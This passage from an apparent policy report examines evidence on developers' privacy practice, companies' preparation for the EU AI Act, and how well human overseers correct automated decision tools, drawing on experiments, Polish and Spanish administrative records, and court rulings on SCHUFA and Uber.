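Outside help was of limited use to those who looked for it. Only four of the 30 developers searched the web for privacy information. In their other 2025 study, Horstmann and colleagues asked 30 other developers to find privacy problems in a description of a fitness app. Each had ten minutes to use what they already knew, ten to search the web and ten to use ChatGPT. They preferred ChatGPT because its answers were clear, although they did not fully trust it. It tended to give generic advice and miss problems specific to the app,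 but this result is probably out of date because the study used ChatGPT-4, which is far behind current models.

Most specialised tools have not been properly tested. *Enhancing Privacy-Preserving Software Development from a Developers' Perspective* (Wijesundara, Warren and Arachchilage, 2025) reviews tools, guidelines and methods that developers had tried out in a study. Of the 273 publications that seemed promising from their titles and abstracts, 22 met the criteria. Most of what researchers have proposed is a proof of concept, and whether it would help a team working to a deadline is unknown.

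### Why the surveys and the laboratory disagree

Survey results and evidence of what developers build could both be accurate, because they measure different behaviour, although some developers surely exaggerate in surveys.

The survey's final measure of practice covered access restrictions, anonymisation and encryption. These are largely security measures, which developers do think about. When the interviewer in the laboratory study asked about privacy, 22 of the 30 developers talked about security and 16 brought up encryption. But the laboratory tasks mainly tested whether developers would ask for consent, respect the purpose for which the app had collected an address, or delete every copy of a record. A programmer who encrypts every connection can therefore truthfully report good practice in the survey and still email advertisements to people who never agreed to them.

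Surveys also ask how often developers do something, while legal compliance depends on whether they did everything necessary in a particular case. Suppose a deletion request requires removing data from the main database, the linked tables and the backups, and a developer remembers each step 70% of the time. That developer could truthfully answer "often" for all three. If the steps are independent, only about 34% of the deletions will be complete (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

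Developers probably do better at work than they did in the laboratory. They had a few hours with unfamiliar code and no company template. They also had no colleague to review their work, who might have caught the missing consent check before release. Fourteen mentioned technical inexperience as a difficulty, and several were students or trainees. The scoring was also strict. But ten of the developers said they would probably have behaved the same way in their jobs, and measurements of phone apps that ignore a user's refusal suggest that many such mistakes reach the public.

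Developers also misreport data collection through honest misunderstanding. Khedkar and colleagues compared the source code of 70 Android apps with the data collection their developers had declared in Google's app store. According to Horstmann and colleagues' summary, developers declared too little in some cases and too much in others. A developer who wanted to hide something would have no reason to declare data that the app does not collect.

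To determine how much each explanation contributes, researchers would need to question developers and then inspect the code those developers released. Until someone does this on a large scale, surveys are reasonable evidence of what developers think about a law but fairly poor evidence of what their products do.

### What companies told interviewers about the AI Act

Evidence on how companies are preparing for the AI Act calls for the same caution, because most of it comes from interviews, often with managers. No company has had to comply with the high-risk duties yet, so the interviewees were describing plans and early steps.

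For *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance* (2025), Lawo, Neifer and colleagues interviewed seven AI specialists in Germany in July and August 2024, around the time the Act entered into force. Four held management roles, and only one, a lead engineer at a real estate company, had an engineering title. The researchers list many "solutions", but several were things interviewees thought companies should do.

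The steps already taken were modest. One interviewee described assigning products already on the market to a likely risk category while the Act was still a draft. Another had seen a flowchart for checking whether the Act affected a given process. A product manager at a retail software company said the company already generalised data into profiles, which changes what a system holds but may have had more to do with the GDPR. The lead engineer expected that companies would in future need a whole extra layer of software to record how people use an AI system and store those records securely, which would be a substantial design change.

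*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) gives a fuller account, based on 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The German AI Association supported the study, and the interviews took place shortly before the Commission proposed its simplification package, so companies had a reason to emphasise the burden. Many participants also spoke under their own names, which gave them a reason not to admit to cutting corners. Civil society organisations also took part and defended the Act.

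The strongest report of changed engineering came from Empion, a recruitment company. Its head of research said that it had analysed risks, validated its systems thoroughly and built safety, testing and transparency mechanisms into their architecture. The Act's drafters would want this from the vendor of a hiring tool. But the account gives no example of a feature that now behaves differently, and she added that the company had always considered such documentation part of good engineering. Empion might therefore have done much of this without the Act.

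Other firms mainly described new processes. A small legal technology company now puts its development work through an extra round of compliance and legal review. At Tiplu, which makes medical software, the head of compliance had spent about a year and a half working with a machine learning developer to turn the Act into internal procedures. The developer's role sounds much like that of Klymenko's go-betweens. Larger companies had begun to set up formal compliance systems across departments.

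Companies brought up documentation constantly, usually to complain about it. A representative of Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, would have preferred registering a system to keeping "20 or 50 required documents" up to date. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with what German banking rules already required. If the overlap is that large, much of the Act's paperwork in regulated industries will describe controls that already existed. Tiplu's head of compliance thought human oversight was the only really new element for companies in those industries.

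Hacker and colleagues report that some firms also stayed away from the rules by deliberately limiting or avoiding high-risk uses, even where they lost business as a result, and that smaller customers hesitated to use AI at all. It is impossible to tell how many of the abandoned products would have been dangerous. An earlier survey by Liebl and Klein (2022), cited by Lawo and colleagues, found that 16% of AI start-ups were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU, but this figure does not show how many did so.

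Interviewees also described a subtler response, in which companies changed how they presented their systems, inside and outside the firm, to make them look less exposed to the Act, and put off a definite technical classification. Customers can encourage this. Tiplu had seen tenders that required a supplier to promise that its product met all legal requirements that might apply, now and in the future, and a sales department can sign such a clause without talking to an engineer.

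Companies were mainly waiting for the harmonised standards, guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and national authorities that could answer questions. Tiplu did not know who would audit it or how, and was unsure what to do immediately and what to postpone. Some firms were deliberately delaying until there was somebody to enforce the rules. A representative of an unnamed industrial engineering company said it was tempting to meet a few basic requirements and trust that the penalties would then be mild, but called this the wrong approach.

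The evidence from 2026 is still thin. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a survey published in July, covers 15 professionals. Eleven worked on projects that the Act affects, and five worked in high-risk contexts. A third of the sample came from research and about a quarter from consulting, so it is a poor guide to how much progress the companies that build such systems have made.

A company has to classify its system before it knows which duties apply, but *Self-Service or Not?* (March 2026) found no earlier empirical study of how practitioners do this. If a vendor's engineers wrongly decide that their tool is not high-risk, they will have no reason to build the log or the override.

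These company interviews all predate the law that delayed the high-risk duties. Participants in Hacker and colleagues' study disagreed about what a delay would do. A representative of SAP, the German software company, said it would not tell its teams to relax and would use the time to learn what regulators expected. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, feared that a postponement would ease the pressure and lead to the same discussions a year later. Researchers could find out who was right by returning to the same companies in late 2027 and asking to see the working feature instead of the plan.

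## Human oversight: experiments and records of use

An override button has no effect until somebody decides to press it, so assessing human oversight requires evidence that people use the feature as well as evidence that it works. Article 14 of the AI Act makes providers responsible for the features, but deployers will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer could comply on paper by entering a recruiter's name in a file. Researchers have tested whether people in that position correct the machine, and some records show how often officials overruled one.

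### How to score an overseer

Researchers score an overseer by comparing each decision with both the machine's advice and the right answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses four categories: following correct advice, following wrong advice, overriding correct advice, and overriding wrong advice, which is the only one in which the person improves on the machine.

An inspector who knows only how often a recruiter overrides a hiring tool can't tell whether she is helping. Suppose the tool makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and she overrides ten, a rate of 10%. If she picks exactly the wrong ones, no errors remain. If she picks at random, she will on average correct one error and spoil nine good recommendations, leaving 18 errors.

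### What a design for oversight contains

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, has collected much of the practical advice. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The table lists things an inspector could look for in a hiring tool, based on this advice.

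| Element | What it requires | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A caseload that leaves enough minutes for each review | Read the times in the log |
| Information | The applicant's file, the reasons for the ranking, and how certain the tool is | Ask a recruiter to explain a ranking |
| Authority | Freedom to overrule the tool without a penalty | Find out what happened to staff who did |
| Stop control | An override that takes effect before the applicant gets an answer | Use it on a test case |
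| Choice of cases | A random sample, plus cases that are uncertain or risky | Compare the reviewed cases with the rest |

The vendor can build the stop control and supply much of the information, but the employer decides how many cases each recruiter handles and how managers treat someone who keeps disagreeing with the tool. These decisions can affect how carefully staff review cases. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

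Airports insert fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals to keep screeners alert when real threats are rare. Screeners are told immediately whether they spotted each one. A hiring tool could do the same with invented applicants whom it deliberately ranks wrongly. The employer would then know what share of bad rankings its recruiters catch.

A second reviewer can also help, especially if neither reviewer knows the other's answer. In the casino described earlier, the system could hide each employee's verdict on a face match until both had answered, so neither could copy the other.

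### Two hours for 200 rejections

Reviewers' time limits how many errors human oversight can catch. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 200 applicants a day, ten of them wrongly, and a recruiter has two hours to review the rejections. If she spends six minutes reading each CV properly, she gets through 20 and catches 80% of the errors among them. If she skims all 200 at 36 seconds each, she catches 10% of the errors.

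| Method | Rejections reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught on average | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim everything | 200 | 10 | 1 | 2 hours |
| Read a random sample | 20 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 hours |
| Read half of the 40 cases the tool is least sure about, which contain six errors | 20 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 hours |
| Read everything | 200 | 10 | 8 | 20 hours |

With better selection, she catches three times as many errors as with a random sample, but she still misses more than seven of the ten. Catching eight would require two and a half full-time recruiters, an expense the employer may have bought the tool to avoid.

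Reviewing the cases the tool marks as uncertain can miss errors it makes with high confidence. If it confidently marks down applicants from certain postcodes, they will not appear among the 40 uncertain cases. Reviewing a random sample finds fewer errors each day but could reveal the pattern over time. In 20 working days the recruiter would read 400 rejections and find about 16 errors, perhaps enough to notice that most came from the same districts.

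### Recruiters and bankers with fair and biased advice

The experiment that most closely resembles the use of a hiring tool comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

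The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. One group decided alone, a second received advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a "fair" AI that did not. Leaving out those two inputs reduced the hiring model's measured accuracy from 91% to 85%.

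The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, although the researchers had warned users of the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always taking the AI's advice.

The choice of model still affected whom the professionals picked. Professionals without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, professionals discriminated against women, and Italian applicants were also disadvantaged. The professionals ignored much of the generic AI's advice, which reduced the effect of its bias, but they ignored just as much of the fair AI's advice.

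Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias, and that they overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Those preferences did influence their choices, but by the same amount with either AI as with none, so the AI neither caused nor reduced discrimination by the overseers. In interviews, 13 participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. They also complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well.

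The Commission's summary of EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for people who see one pair of applicants at a time. Discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, and a single pair doesn't show selection rates. The experiment did not test a trained overseer who sees the results for each group and is told to look for bias. The stakes were also low, at about €6 for a recruiter.

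### Radiologists who followed wrong advice

Other professionals make the opposite mistake of trusting the machine too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

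| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures show that appointing a qualified person is not enough, but they don't predict how many errors a real product would cause, because the researchers simulated the AI and made it fail in 30% of the later cases.

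The difference between the recruiters and the radiologists may come from the task. Many recruiters believe they can judge people better than software can, as did the professionals in the Commission's study. A radiologist who has just seen ten correct suggestions has a better reason to trust the next one. A designer therefore can't assume overseers will always err in the same direction, and has to find out how they behave with the particular tool.

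### Judging before or after seeing the advice

A popular remedy is to make people record their own view before they see the AI's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in an online experiment modelled on RisCanvi, a system that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The AI's assessment matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the last.

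| Result | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgement correct in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's wrong assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

In the top row, the people who judged first had not yet seen the wrong advice, so the row is weaker support for judging first than it looks. Once they had seen the advice, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2%. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment outright. Many others moved to "medium", so the advice had made them doubt evidence they had read correctly.

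In a second experiment, 260 people rated guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly suggested guilt, the average rating was 18.1 among people who had not yet seen the advice and 28.2 among those who had. The wrong advice therefore still influenced people, even though the researchers had made the cases easier.

Judging first therefore protects the initial opinion better than the final decision. It also means people form that opinion without the benefit of good advice. A hiring tool could make the method more useful by saving the recruiter's first judgement and sending any case where it differs from the ranking to a colleague. Otherwise, the recruiter may abandon a correct judgement. Agudo and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Green and Chen and by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who judged first did better, so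 the method probably has some value, though how much it helps depends on the task.

### Do explanations help?

The professionals in Italy and Germany did not follow the fair AI any more than the biased one, even though the screen showed them how each characteristic, including gender, had affected an applicant's grade. Designers often add such explanations to counter automation bias.

Explanations can even make human oversight worse. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, written reasoning made people more likely to be wrong when the AI was wrong. Highlighting the relevant text had no significant effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a biased answer from a language model often kept their original diagnosis or gave a worse one. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect, although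 the estimates are very imprecise.

Designs that require some work from the overseer have had better results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which combining explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved predictions of diabetes. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing how confident the AI was helped people follow its correct advice and resist its wrong advice. Reflective questions encouraged people to challenge the AI's reasoning, but users still tended to follow wrong advice.

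Another approach is to hide the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the AI's answers improved their accuracy on the questions it had got right, but not meaningfully on the others. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. A recruiter could similarly check whether an applicant has the required licence without knowing how the tool ranked them.

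These are mostly short experiments in which errors were common. A recruiter who sees only one bad ranking a month may stop reading the explanations and click through the reflective questions without thinking about them.

### Polish job centres: 0.58%

Poland's job centres provide an unusually detailed record of oversight in daily work. From 2014 an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get, though counsellors could change the result. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The third profile shut people out of most programmes.

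Counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases, according to official figures in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Many counsellors knew about the option, since 49.3% of them had used it at least once, but they had to write a justification for each change, which took time and could attract an inspection by the ministry. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

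Counsellors had little time in any case. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor. Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes that December, and in 2015, 69% took no more than four minutes. An inspector who tried the override in the software would have found that it worked, but the procedures around it made it burdensome to use.

However, the figure of 0.58% understates the counsellors' influence. They asked the questions, interpreted the replies and chose which of the preset answers to enter. The list of obstacles to work had no suitable option for homeless people, so one counsellor might enter "too much competition" and another "health restrictions". One counsellor described making sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their automatic score. The software recorded none of this as an override. Unemployed people could not see which answers the counsellor had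 ticked and had no right of appeal, so this discretion gave them little protection.

*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, attributes the clerks' behaviour to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology. A software designer controls only the technology. Poland abandoned profiling in 2019, as GISWatch records, instead of improving oversight. Its Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that the system lacked a proper basis in statute.

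Spanish officials also usually agreed with their risk-assessment tools. An external audit of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. Officials using RisCanvi, which assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending, disagreed with it 3.2% of the time. About two in ten of the prisoners it classified as high-risk reoffended. A prisoner can be at high risk without being more likely than not to reoffend, so officials who agreed with the label were not necessarily mistaken. To judge their decisions, a researcher would need to know which ratings were wrong given the information available at the time.

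### SCHUFA, Uber and Ola

European courts have begun to examine whether human involvement in automated decisions is real or only formal. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve every result. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a Dutch consultation document, quotes the European guidelines, under which a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement".

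SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how the score worked, and the agency said the bank had made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost all consumer loan applications from people with low scores. If only the bank's final step counted, the rule on automated decisions would not cover the agency, and the bank usually could not explain the score.

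The ruling matters for toolmakers because Article 25 of the GDPR often does not apply to them. By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores applicants might be making the decision itself if employers nearly always follow the score. A high rate of agreement, like the rates in Poland and Spain, could then become evidence against the vendor.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications, and the reviewers had not spoken to the drivers. The court also treated Ola's fraud probability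 scores and earnings profiles, which affected the work drivers received, as part of automated decision-making.

Like the Italian decisions on food delivery riders, these rulings give companies a reason to make human review meaningful. But the Amsterdam court mainly ordered the companies to explain their decisions to drivers. The judgments do not show whether either company later gave its reviewers more time or better tools.

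### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security. A government can adopt a flawed tool on the assumption that a person will catch its errors, and when the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

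A fatal crash in Arizona shows how blame can shift to the human overseer. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. She had clearly neglected her job, but Uber had designed that job to consist of watching a machine that nearly always worked. US accident investigators also criticised the company for not doing enough to keep drivers attentive. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

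Koulu similarly criticizes EU policy, warning that human oversight could become "an empty procedural shell" used to justify automation. This resembles Edelman's account of symbolic compliance, with the human overseer in the role of the equal opportunity office.

There are good replies to Green. In *Better together*, Corrêa sets out the case that oversight can reduce bias and error and make identifiable people accountable. A named overseer gives a rejected applicant somebody to appeal to, even if that person misses many errors. In a case study of lending, HIIG found human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases, where the relevant facts may not be in the data. The study examined how lenders work and did not measure whether their judgement led to better loans.

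Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging study with 20 trainee doctors, argues that hospitals can now use simulated cases to test oversight cheaply before using a tool on patients. The trainees' level of training made a large difference, but the size of that difference is uncertain with so few participants.

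The experiments support Green most strongly where the AI gives its answer first and a busy person confirms it, which is also the arrangement he has criticised most recently. *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes an interview in which he said that overseers are often "on a tight schedule". Results for guided reflection and for splitting up tasks suggest that his claim is too broad if it means that people can never oversee an algorithm well. But a law that merely requires a person to be present will probably produce the cheapest arrangement, which is the one he describes.

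### Preparing for Article 14

There is little public evidence about preparation for Article 14, and most of it consists of plans. No provider appears to have published a test of how many errors its customers' staff catch. The duty does not apply yet, and the European standard meant to guide providers is unfinished.

Automation bias is also hard to prove. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that to show that a machine misled an overseer, somebody must know what the right decision was. A later biopsy may show whether a mammogram was read correctly. But for a shortlist of job applicants, the vendor and the employer may hold different views of fairness, and the Act does not make clear whose view the recruiter should apply. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias in a particular case.

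A vendor could avoid part of this problem by planting indisputable errors, such as ranking an applicant without a required licence above one who has it. It could then measure how many of them its customers' recruiters catch under a normal caseload, and compare the results for two versions of the interface. The test would cost little compared with building the tool. But if the recruiters missed most of the errors, the vendor would have written evidence that its oversight does not work, so it might prefer to file a description of the override button instead of running the test.
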